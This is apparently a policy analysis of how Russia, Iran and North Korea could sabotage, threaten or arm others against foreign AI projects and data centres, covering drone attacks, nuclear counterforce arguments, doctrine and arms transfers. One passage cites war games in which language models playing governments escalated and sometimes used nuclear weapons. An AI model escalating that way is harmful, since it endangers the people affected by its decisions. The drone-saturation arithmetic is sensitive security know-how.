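The evidence does not support counting all four cases as Russian attacks. Three serious incidents in three months look suspicious, and the *Eagle S* was carrying Russian oil, but The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence agencies were coming to believe that accidents had caused the recent damage.

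Even if some of the cable breaks were deliberate, they did little to slow computing. Internet traffic moved to other cables, and customers noticed few problems. Losing a power cable matters more to a data centre, but the Estonian and Finnish grids both kept working after they lost one. To isolate a large AI site, a saboteur would have to cut several connections at about the same time, which would be much harder to pass off as an accident.

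### Who could reach what

These judgements combine each state's known weapons with its record abroad.

| State | Texas | The Gulf | Northern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Agents or smuggled drones, deniably; missiles only as open war | Long-range missiles, openly | Arson and cable damage, deniably; missiles and drones, openly |
| Iran | Hired criminals, with a poor record of success | Drones and missiles, openly | Hired criminals, deniably |
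| North Korea | Missiles, only as open war | Little known ability | Little known ability |

Iran also has partners nearer to some of the targets. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, have greatly increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia, which is building large AI data centres. Iran could encourage an attack there without launching it itself.

North Korea's most valuable targets are probably South Korea's memory-chip factories rather than data centres. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and SK Hynix has a large complex at Icheon, roughly 100 kilometres from the border and easily within reach of short-range missiles. North Korea could not plausibly deny such an attack, which would probably start a war that its government might not survive.

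Russia and North Korea could also damage electronics over a wide area by detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, but that would be a nuclear attack rather than sabotage.

### Nets, interceptors and mountains

Before the war, AWS used guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these were not designed to stop missiles. The cheapest additions are nets to catch drones and equipment to jam their navigation. Systems that shoot drones down are among the most expensive. According to Reuters, the UAE is considering interceptors, jamming, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems for its campus.

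Air defence is affordable beside the cost of an AI data centre. A battery of Iron Dome, Israel's short-range system, costs roughly $100 million, or 0.2 percent of a $50 billion site, though its interceptors cost extra. The difficulty is that a site may have to stop every drone. If an attacker sent 20 drones and each had a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would hit is

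1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent.

If each drone's chance of hitting were cut to 1 percent, an attack with 20 drones would still have an 18 percent chance of at least one hit. The drones would cost $700,000 in total, at about $35,000 each, a common estimate for Iran's Shahed drones. US federal law also generally bars companies from jamming or shooting down drones over their own property.

The UAE may also build some facilities underground and put the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal both expect or allow for extra cost, but neither gives a figure. Burial protects the chips better than the site as a whole, because power lines still have to come in and a gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat that has to be released at the surface.

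Dispersal makes each site less valuable to an attacker. According to Reuters' sources, the UAE will now probably spread most of its campus across the country but will keep the first gigawatt where it is. The French website KultureGeek notes in *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* that scattered sites need more high-speed links and are harder to use as a single supercomputer. This drawback matters most for training a large model, since smaller sites can answer users' questions independently.

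Some companies are trying to protect their data centres by keeping the locations secret. An Oracle executive told The National that the company was reluctant to reveal all its locations in case "bad actors" found them (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Secrecy might protect an ordinary cloud site in an industrial district, but it is unlikely to hide a gigawatt campus from satellites, and Iran was able to locate Stargate UAE.

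Data is much easier to protect than buildings. The same executive described a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets a government's cloud move to another country while remaining under that government's laws. An AI developer could similarly keep copies of its weights and latest checkpoints on another continent. Storing a few terabytes costs very little, but each extra copy gives thieves another target.

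## Nuclear threats and the fear of losing a second strike

Burying a data centre inside a mountain might protect it from drones, but would not protect the surrounding country from nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are Russia's strongest means of disrupting an AI project, and also what it would most fear losing to one. If AI might let a rival disarm Russia, Russian leaders would have good reason to threaten nuclear war before that happened. The actual danger to Russia depends on whether anyone could destroy or block such a large arsenal, but its leaders would act on their own judgement of whether someone could.

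### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and the means of launching them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could make a successful counterforce attack possible by the mid-2030s. He thinks the main obstacle so far has been cost. The attacker has to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines almost simultaneously, before the defender can launch on warning (fire its missiles before any enemy warhead lands). The attacker also has to shoot down any surviving missiles the defender launches, and be willing to use nuclear weapons.

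Pimpale measures the difficulty by the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building interceptors is a losing strategy. That would change if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. The AI would only have to do most of the design, testing and paperwork for satellites, missiles and underwater drones, which would not require superintelligence.

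Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the accounts he uses from two American rocket companies suggest a smaller saving. Production makes up 31 to 51 percent of their spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI eliminated the cost of research and administration, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by 70 to 80 percent. Some of that is plausible, because the price of parts also includes research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

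In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges that a surprise attack would be most feasible in peacetime. Russia's mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most of its submarines in port, so the attacker would have only a few submarines to find. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while Russian leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Pimpale estimates that the United States or China could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

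He treats Russia only as a target, because he expects it to depend on open-weight models several years behind the frontier. The lag is a matter of months by current estimates, so Russian engineers might get more help from AI than he assumes. They would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

### What the attacker would have to find and stop

Submarines at sea are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for submarines, which are getting quieter while the ocean gets noisier. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker.

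AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, including the wake a submarine leaves on the surface and the disturbance its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale finds that none of these methods is decisive alone. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so it is one-eighth as strong at twice the range. Laser pulses from satellites can detect submarines about 200 metres down, but not through cloud or ice. Underwater drones could follow a submarine after something else had found it, but small ones soon run short of power.

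The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War. Pimpale quotes a commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who claimed that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy accepts that the Americans had an advantage, but says it was never enough for a disarming strike. Russian submarines now patrol near home, where the Russian navy can protect them. But these waters are often shallow, which makes a submarine's wake easier to see from space.

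AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because machine learning works well for picking out a particular kind of truck in millions of satellite images. But hiding the truck is cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, suggested netting over roads and decoy vehicles. The defender could use either without having AI as good as the attacker's. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, AI could also help the defender, for example by inserting fake images into satellite feeds or steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

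Missile defence would have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each missile would give a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles. He thinks cheap production could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, enough to stop the few dozen surviving missiles but probably not an intact arsenal. Winter-Levy cited a possible American cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

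The attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Only very long radio waves reach submarines underwater, and the stations that transmit them are large, fixed targets. American aircraft can transmit instead, but with about a ninth of the power, so an enemy could jam them. Pimpale knows most about the American system and assumes that Russia's is similar. Silos would be harder to cut off because a country can bury many cables cheaply.

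AI might also find weaknesses in the software of these networks. But James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that cutting command links would disarm a country only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and Russia might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

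| Step | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying silos | Physics | The warheads are accurate enough but take minutes to arrive |
| Finding submarines at sea | Physics and cost | Signals fade quickly in water, and the ocean is enormous |
| Finding mobile launchers | Cost | The sensors exist, but so do cheap decoys |
| Stopping the surviving missiles | Cost | Interceptors work some of the time, so the attacker needs a great many |
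| Jamming orders to submarines | Physics | Few kinds of radio wave reach them |
| Hacking command networks | Conjecture | Outsiders do not know what weaknesses exist |
| Making weapons ten times cheaper | Conjecture | AI has not yet done this in any comparable industry |
| Detecting neutrinos from a submarine's reactor | Conjecture | Nobody has shown that a small enough detector is possible |

Pimpale's argument depends most on weapons becoming ten times cheaper. Otherwise, the steps limited by cost remain too expensive, and he does not claim that physics alone would be enough for the attacker.

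Fearon's main objection applies even if every step becomes affordable. A disarming strike requires thousands of pieces of equipment to work together the first time, and no one can rehearse it against the real target. An AI system could estimate the chance of success, but no one could check its estimate against data from earlier attempts. Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply accept an AI system's claim to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

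These are good reasons to think that a cautious leader would not order such a strike. They are less reassuring about Russia's behaviour, because Russian leaders could fear an attack that would never work. Edward Geist of RAND warned in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate". These reasons also depend on defenders having time to adapt, and Lalwani concedes that a very rapid advance in AI could change her conclusion.

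### The arithmetic of 1,700 warheads and 50

To avoid any retaliation, an attacker has to destroy every warhead. If it destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance of destroying all n is p^n. The table compares an arsenal of 1,700 warheads, roughly the number Russia deploys, with one of 50, a little below the usual estimate for North Korea.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | 50 warheads: average left | 50 warheads: chance of none left | 1,700 warheads: average left | 1,700 warheads: chance of none left |
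|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 170 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 0.5 | About 60% | 17 | 1 in 26 million |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 1.7 | 18% |

With a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, the attacker would have a 60 percent chance of disarming the small arsenal completely but would almost certainly fail against the large one. To have the same 60 percent chance against 1,700 warheads, it would need about a 99.97 percent chance of destroying each.

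The bottom row also shows the effect missile defence could have. An attacker that destroyed 99 percent of the warheads and then intercepted 90 percent of the rest would stop 99.9 percent. Interception would cut its risk of being hit by at least one North Korean warhead from 40 percent to 5 percent, but against Russia the risk would still be 82 percent.

However, the warheads' chances of survival are not independent, because several warheads share a missile and dozens share a submarine. If the 1,700 warheads were spread evenly over 300 targets and the attacker destroyed each target with 99 percent probability, an average of 17 warheads would still survive. The chance of none surviving would rise from 1 in 26 million to about 5 percent, because the attacker would need 300 successes instead of 1,700.

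Command links create a much larger shared weakness. If the attacker had a 10 percent chance of cutting all of Russia's links for long enough to find and destroy the remaining weapons, the chance of no retaliation would be at least 10 percent, whether Russia had 1,700 warheads or 17,000. For the arsenal of 50, the same weakness would raise the chance of no retaliation only from about 60 percent to 64 percent.

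Russia therefore has more to fear from a failure of command than from the loss of individual weapons. Its obvious remedy is to let more people, or machines, launch without orders from Moscow, which increases the risk of a launch by mistake. North Korea could lose the weapons themselves, so its leaders have more reason to fire early in a crisis.

The threat to North Korea could also come from a country without nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute points out that South Korea already plans to destroy North Korean weapons with conventional missiles, and asks how better AI tracking would affect that plan.

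### What the end of New START changes

With New START gone, Russia can load its stored warheads, but that would do little to solve this problem. If it added 60 percent to the example's 1,700 warheads without adding targets, the average number of surviving warheads would rise from 17 to 27, but the chance that none survived would stay at 5 percent. Spreading the warheads over 480 targets instead would cut that chance to under 1 percent, but building that many launchers would take years.

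Concealment would be faster. New START barred Russia and the United States from interfering with each other's satellites and, with some exceptions, from hiding weapons covered by the treaty. It no longer prevents Russia from using more decoys and camouflage. These would help Russia's weapons survive, but American planners would know less about the arsenal and might prepare for a larger one than Russia has.

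*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes the current period as the first since the early 1970s without formal limits on the major powers' nuclear arsenals. A new treaty could also cap the tracking satellites and interceptors that Russia would fear. Pimpale doubts that the country leading in AI would agree, because only the other side would gain. That may be too pessimistic, since the leader would also gain if a cap persuaded Russia not to keep its forces on permanent hair-trigger alert.

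### AI and automatic retaliation

Russia already has a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack kills its leaders. The Soviet Union built it during the Cold War and called it Perimeter, though Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, while Pimpale and Modern War Institute describe a system that would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers. The difference matters because an officer could still refuse to act on a false alarm.

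North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces goes further on paper. If an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" could mean that officers would follow a prearranged plan. Either way, the clause is meant to persuade an attacker that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation.

A system like this does not need cutting-edge AI. Goldstein and Salib imagine one that launches unless somebody sends it a coded message at regular intervals. They also suggest that a weaker country could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm everyone. Missile defence could not stop that, but the threat would be hard to believe because the country making it would be among the first victims.

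Russian officials say that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. Zatsepina cites defence ministry experts who wrote in 2021 that AI should analyse the military situation and officials should make the final decision. But she also cites research showing that Russian specialists still debate whether to automate parts of the early-warning and command systems. She notes that even if a person gives the order, an AI system could narrow their choices or leave them less time to think.

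Some of the evidence for this danger comes from war games in which language models played governments. In a 2024 study that Zatsepina cites, the models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. She calls such experiments limited and stylised, and they do not show how a military would use AI. Nobody outside the Russian government can say how much AI its nuclear command uses.

Votes at the United Nations are a rough guide to what governments will promise. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 110 states in favour. Russia and North Korea again voted against, as did the United States. The votes are better evidence that nuclear-armed states do not want other countries to regulate their command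 systems than that the opponents plan to hand launch decisions to machines, since the American government had already said it would never do so.

### Would an AI project meet the published conditions for nuclear use?

On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a new version of the document that sets out Russia's nuclear policy. It allows the president to consider using nuclear weapons in five situations:

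- reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or an ally;
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or its forces abroad;
- an attack on critical government or military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response;
- a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus;
- reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that then cross Russia's border.

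Training an AI model meets none of these conditions, even if Russian leaders are certain that it will become a superintelligence. A cyber attack by that model on Russia's nuclear command would probably meet the third. The weapons in Pimpale's scenario fall between these cases, because the document lists missile defence and strike systems in space among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter, but deploying them is not one of the five conditions.

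North Korea's law is looser. It permits nuclear use if an attack on the leadership or important strategic sites has begun or appears imminent. It also permits nuclear use in any other crisis that threatens the state's existence and leaves no alternative. Kim could claim that a foreign AI project had created such a crisis, and that claim would be easier to defend if the project had helped South Korea locate his missiles.

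A government can do a great deal with nuclear weapons before it uses one. This table lists the main steps in order of severity.

| Step | Precedent | Russia's 2024 policy | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Putin's warning to outsiders on the day he invaded Ukraine | No condition | No condition |
| Change of doctrine | The Russian policy and the North Korean law themselves | No condition | No condition |
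| Higher alert | Putin's order of 27 February 2022 | No condition | Requires constant readiness |
| Nuclear test | North Korea, 2017 | No condition | No condition |
| High-altitude explosion as an attack | None, though the superpowers tested such weapons until 1962 | One of the five | One of the law's conditions |
| Limited use on the battlefield or against one target | None since 1945 | One of the five | One of the law's conditions |

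Russia or North Korea could take any of the first four steps tomorrow in response to an AI project without departing from its published rules. Russia might also revise its doctrine to name AI-enabled attacks on nuclear forces as a reason for retaliation, which would be a fairly easy way to tell the United States what it fears most.

A nuclear test would be a stronger signal. Russia has not carried one out since the Soviet test of 1990, but it withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning such tests in 2023. A test would show that its leaders were willing to accept diplomatic damage, though it would give little evidence of whether they would fight over AI.

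A high-altitude explosion would have a more direct military purpose. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged satellites and put out streetlights in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away. A similar explosion today could disable many of the satellites an attacker would need to track submarines and launchers. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, but Putin denied it. Using one would also destroy Chinese and Russian satellites, so it would make sense only if Russian leaders thought a disarming attack was close.

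### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia has made many nuclear threats since 2022 but has not used nuclear weapons. On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. In September 2022, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. Western countries later gave Ukraine tanks, fighter aircraft and missiles that could reach into Russia. Putin approved a new nuclear policy on the day that Ukraine first fired American long-range missiles into Russia. Two days later, Russia responded by firing a new type of missile with a conventional payload.

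Ukraine has also done things that seem to meet the published conditions. In May 2024, before the new policy, its drones damaged a radar that gives warning of nuclear attack. In 2025 it attacked the bases of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and it regularly sends large numbers of drones across the border. In October 2026 it struck Russia's AI supercomputers. Russia did not respond to any of these attacks with nuclear weapons. Evidently it might use them when the conditions are met, but won't necessarily do so.

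The threats had some effect. The United States did not send troops or try to close Ukraine's airspace, and it delayed sending several kinds of weapons for months or years. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent. Russian threats seem to have helped keep American forces out of the war, but they did not stop a long series of smaller steps to support Ukraine.

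AI development seems to advance in small steps. A nuclear red line works best when both sides can see when someone crosses it, as when an army crosses a border. There is no equally clear moment when a better model becomes intolerable, and the developer can always argue that the next training run is only slightly larger than the last. A nuclear strike is also far too severe a punishment for one training run. An American president might reasonably doubt that Russia would risk its own destruction over a model whose capabilities nobody yet understood. This is less of a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a rival can respond to a small advance with small acts of sabotage.

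Goldstein and Salib observe that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough, which is why the United States could not deter the invasion of Ukraine with its own arsenal. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. He also notes that a state can raise the risk gradually, so a nuclear threat does not have to be all-or-nothing.

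This suggests that Russia's threats would become more credible as a rival used AI to build weapons. Russian leaders would care more than American ones about whether Russia kept its second strike, and thousands of submarine-tracking drones or orbiting interceptors would be much easier to recognise than a dangerous model. A red line against deploying them would be clearer than one against training an AI system, and it would match dangers that Russia's policy already lists. But by then the rival would already have the AI and could design replacements for anything it agreed to give up.

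Russian ideas about deterrence make an early threat more likely. According to Zatsepina, the Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" than to the English "deterrence". The Western idea centres on threatening a response to an attack, while the Russian one includes acting first to limit what an opponent can do, using conventional weapons, information and diplomacy as well as nuclear weapons. The Russian approach also favours ambiguity, and under its 2024 policy Russia aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

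Zatsepina also describes "reflexive control", the practice of shaping an opponent's view of a situation so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. A Russian warning about AI could therefore be sincere, an attempt to make American politicians slow their own companies down, or both. An analyst who assumed that Russia thinks about deterrence as the United States does might dismiss a real warning or overreact to a false one. Zatsepina fears that AI systems trained on the same assumption would make the same error faster. This risk is plausible, but her evidence comes from Russian doctrine, officials' statements and other scholars' work, not from observed AI systems.

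### Iran's reasons to want a bomb

Iran has no known nuclear weapons, but AI could make acquiring one more attractive. Fearon points to North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies. He expects AI to improve the targeting of conventional weapons, and thinks such advantages are most useful against countries without a nuclear deterrent. A government that expected its enemies' missiles and intelligence to keep improving might decide that only a nuclear weapon could offset their advantage.

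Iran's leaders have stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than fear of superintelligence. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran twice and killed its supreme leader, but they have not attacked North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. AI probably adds little to Iran's motives, although the Revolutionary Guards already blame American AI companies for helping to choose assassination targets. There is no public evidence that fear of a foreign AI project has influenced Iran's nuclear decisions.

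AI would also make building a bomb more dangerous. Better analysis of satellite images and intercepted messages could reveal the work before it was finished, and Iran's enemies have shown that they would attack. Iran's first few weapons would be especially vulnerable. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of five warheads would have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all.

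## Arms and technology passed between these states

A government risks retaliation if it fires a missile at a data centre or threatens nuclear war. It can reduce that risk by instead arming another government that already wants to fight. It can also trade technology for supplies it lacks, or prolong a crisis that ties down the leading power's troops, spies and senior officials.

In the earlier invented example, a state that stood to gain 50 from a successful attack and lose 100 in a war did not fire its missiles. If it gave them to a partner instead, the chance of success might fall from 40 to 25 percent, the chance of a war that reached the supplier from 30 to 5 percent, and the direct loss from 5 to 2. The expected gain would then be 12.5 and the expected loss 7, so the state would supply the missiles. However, this calculation leaves out that the partner would choose the targets, and few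 governments at war would use scarce missiles to address another state's fear of superintelligence.

### North Korean shells, missiles and soldiers

A panel of UN experts monitored sanctions on North Korea for 15 years. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, while the experts were investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean arms. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. These figures come from the team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025).

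| What North Korea sent | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Shells and rockets, according to one member government | Up to 9 million | January to mid-December 2024 |
| Shells and rockets, according to the Open Source Centre, a research group | 4.2 to 5.8 million | August 2023 to March 2025 |
| Ballistic missiles | At least 100 | 2024 |
| Long-range guns, rocket launchers and their support vehicles | More than 200 | 2024 |
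| Soldiers | More than 11,000, then at least 3,000 more | Late 2024, then January to March 2025 |

All eleven governments oppose the trade, and many of the team's claims rest on the word of a single unnamed member. The two shell estimates are also far apart, although the lower one covers a longer period. Part of the difference is that the Open Source Centre counted only the two main calibres. South Korean military intelligence later put the total at more than 15 million by early 2026, expressed as 152-millimetre shells, according to the Ukrainian outlet Telegraf. Whichever figure is right, Russia came to depend on these supplies. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that North Korea met up to half of Russia's needs in the main calibres by the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Što se događa?*

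The evidence for the missiles is stronger, because investigators have handled the wreckage. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, found Korean lettering on missile parts in Ukraine. One part bore the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. That would mean the missile reached the battlefield within months of leaving the factory. Russia and North Korea both acknowledged the deployment of North Korean soldiers in April 2025. South Korean military intelligence estimates that more than 6,100 have been killed or wounded, more than 2,000 of them killed, and that about 9,000 are still in Russia's Kursk region, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says*.

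### What North Korea received

A South Korean state institute estimates that the arms and troops North Korea supplied to Russia were worth about $11 billion by late 2025 and expects the total to reach roughly $16 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* (2026). Bloomberg Economics puts North Korea's gain at $22 billion between 2022 and 2025, according to 24 Канал's *Ким Чен Ын заработал 22 миллиарда долларов на войне России против Украины* (2026). The institute's figures imply about $5 billion for 2026, less than the $7.4 billion that North Korean hackers stole that year by TRM's count. But the arms trade is harder to replace, because North Korea's munitions factories have no other customer as large as Russia.

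Russia has paid North Korea partly in goods. In 2024 North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels of oil from a Russian terminal in about eight months, although UN sanctions allow North Korea only 500,000 barrels a year from all suppliers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also reports that Russia supplied jamming equipment and at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones. The team does not list AI chips among the payments, and Russia is so short of them that it would have little reason to part with any.

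North Korea is also gaining experience. A later report by the team, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. At an average wage of $7,500 a year, even 30,000 workers would earn only $225 million, and what they learn may be worth more. The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) reports that two American research institutes argue technicians will return to Pyongyang knowing how to mass-produce drones.

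### Iranian drones made in Russia

The drones at Alabuga are a Russian version of Iran's Shahed, which flies to a target and explodes on it. Russia agreed to pay $1.7 billion for the technology after invading Ukraine in 2022, according to the Associated Press' *Russia is sending upgraded drones used in the Ukraine war to Iran* (2026). Iran first shipped the drones in pieces. Russia later opened its own production line and named its version Geran. By August 2025 Alabuga was making more than 5,500 a month, a Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN, and Russia was doing about 90 percent of the work itself.

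That success weakened Iran's position because Russia no longer needed Iranian factories. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, Russian support was "primarily rhetorical", according to CSIS's *The Limits of Russia’s Friendship*. A European official told the Associated Press that Iranian officials felt "deeply disappointed".

Russia did much more in 2026. It began sharing the locations of American forces with Iran almost as soon as the war started, according to Delaney Soliday of the Center for a New American Security. *Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks* (Balmforth and Irish) reports a Ukrainian assessment that Russian satellites had made dozens of surveys of sites across the Middle East, and that Russian and Iranian hackers were working together. The images are especially valuable to Iran because it has few military satellites. *Russia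 is giving Iran specific advice on drone tactics* (Paton Walsh, 2026) cites a Western official who told CNN that Russia was also advising Iran on tactics. In Ukraine, Russia sends Shahed drones in waves that keep changing course to confuse air defences.

Russia appears to have sent weapons to Iran. American and European officials said in March that Russia was sending upgraded drones, though they did not know how many. *Russia shipping drones, explosives to rebuild Iran’s supply after US, Israeli strikes* (Reyes, 2026) cites an NBC report that more than two dozen Russian ships had crossed the Caspian Sea with drone parts and explosives by August. The Kremlin calls such reports false. According to Ynet, President Trump said he believed Russia was giving Iran limited help and compared it to American help for Ukraine.

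Much of the detail about Russia's aid to Iran comes from Ukraine, which gains if Washington sees Russia as a party to the Iran war. The claim that Russia helped at all has better support. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Dan Caine, America's most senior general, confirmed it. The table separates what the evidence supports from what people only suspect.

| Russian help | Evidence | Status |
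|---|---|---|
| Air defence for North Korea | One government reports at least one Pantsir | Probable |
| Better missile guidance for North Korea | One government says Russia shared data from missiles fired at Ukraine, and their accuracy seems to have improved | Probable |
| Satellites for North Korea | Putin publicly offered help in 2023 | Offered, delivery unproven |
| Submarine reactor for North Korea | South Korea and the United States are watching for Russian help | Suspected only |
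| Targeting intelligence for Iran | Caine's confirmation and several Western officials | Confirmed in outline |
| Drones and parts for Iran | Unnamed officials and documents | Probable, quantities unknown |
| Portable anti-aircraft missiles for Iran | Reports that Russia promised thousands | Promised, delivery unproven |

The submarine would matter most to the nuclear balance, because it could give North Korea a weapon that is hard to find. Its hull is nearly complete, but outsiders do not know whether it has a working reactor. Shin Jong-woo, a South Korean defence analyst, told Reuters that there was not enough evidence to decide whether Russia had supplied technology. In November Russia's FSB and a North Korean intelligence agency signed an agreement to protect each other's secrets, including those at Russia's highest level of secrecy (Bremer, 2026, *Russia, North Korea signed agreement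 on protecting classified information*). The two governments evidently expect to share sensitive material, but the agreement does not show that they have shared a reactor design.

### The value of a second crisis

Russia benefited from the Iran war, though it did not start it. Al Majalla's *China and Russia's calculated backing of Iran* describes how the war drew American attention and firepower away from Ukraine and let Russia postpone planned budget cuts. Sharing a few satellite images with Iran is an easy way for Russia to prolong such a benefit.

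The same method could slow a government's response to an AI crisis, because intelligence analysts, air-defence batteries and the president's time are all limited. Russian images of the Gulf could also help Iran attack the data centres there, although there is no public evidence that they guided the strikes on Amazon's. Private companies are harder to distract. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout the Iran war, so a second crisis is more likely to weaken the government's supervision of AI than to slow its development. Weaker supervision would be a bad result for Russian leaders if they feared a reckless race.

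### Small computers that recognise targets

The AI in an attack drone is usually a small program that picks out a truck or a building in a camera image. These programs can have only a few million parameters, and anyone can download one. They run on computer modules that companies sell for robots and security cameras.

Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. A recovered V2U contained a Chinese-made computer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. The same month, a Ukrainian general reported finding a Jetson module and a thermal camera in a Shahed-type drone. American sanctions ban the sale of these modules to Russia, but distributors in China and Hong Kong resell many such parts. North Korea uses similar middlemen. Conflict Armament Research traced about three-quarters of the foreign electronics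 in one North Korean missile to American companies.

Nvidia's cheapest Orin kit costs $249. Putting one in every drone at a factory that makes 5,500 a month would cost about $16 million a year, a small fraction of the price of a training cluster. Customs officers would find it very difficult to stop such a small trade in parts that also have thousands of civilian uses.

Finding an AI module in the wreckage does not show how autonomous the drone was. According to Babel, a Ukrainian outlet relaying the Financial Times, the operator of a new Geran can mark a target on camera, and the drone then attacks it automatically. A person still chooses the target, but jamming the radio link after that no longer protects the target. If the Ukrainian account is correct, the V2U goes further and can choose its own targets, though this is hard to prove from wreckage.

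Iran has asked Russia for these advanced Gerans, Babel reports. Ukraine shoots down about 60 percent of the jet-powered versions, against 90 to 95 percent of the others. Speed probably accounts for most of the difference. If five jet drones attacked a data centre and each had a 40 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would hit is

1 − 0.6^5 = 92 percent.

If each older drone has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is only 23 percent. Gulf defences differ from Ukraine's, but the comparison shows how much a better design can raise the chance of success without more drones.

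### Could these weapons spread faster than anyone can restrict them?

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), the film-maker and political scientist Charles Ferguson argues that restricting AI weapons is close to hopeless because the ingredients, including drone designs, explosives, graphics processors and open models, are already widely available and easy to hide. But he also argues that AI strongly favours major powers, because future wars will involve huge drone forces controlled by models in large data centres.

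A drone needs only a cheap module to recognise a truck, and Russia, North Korea and Iran can spread drones of this kind. They are poorly placed to supply a system that directs 10,000 drones at once, because that requires much more computing power, reliable communications and a great deal of combat data.

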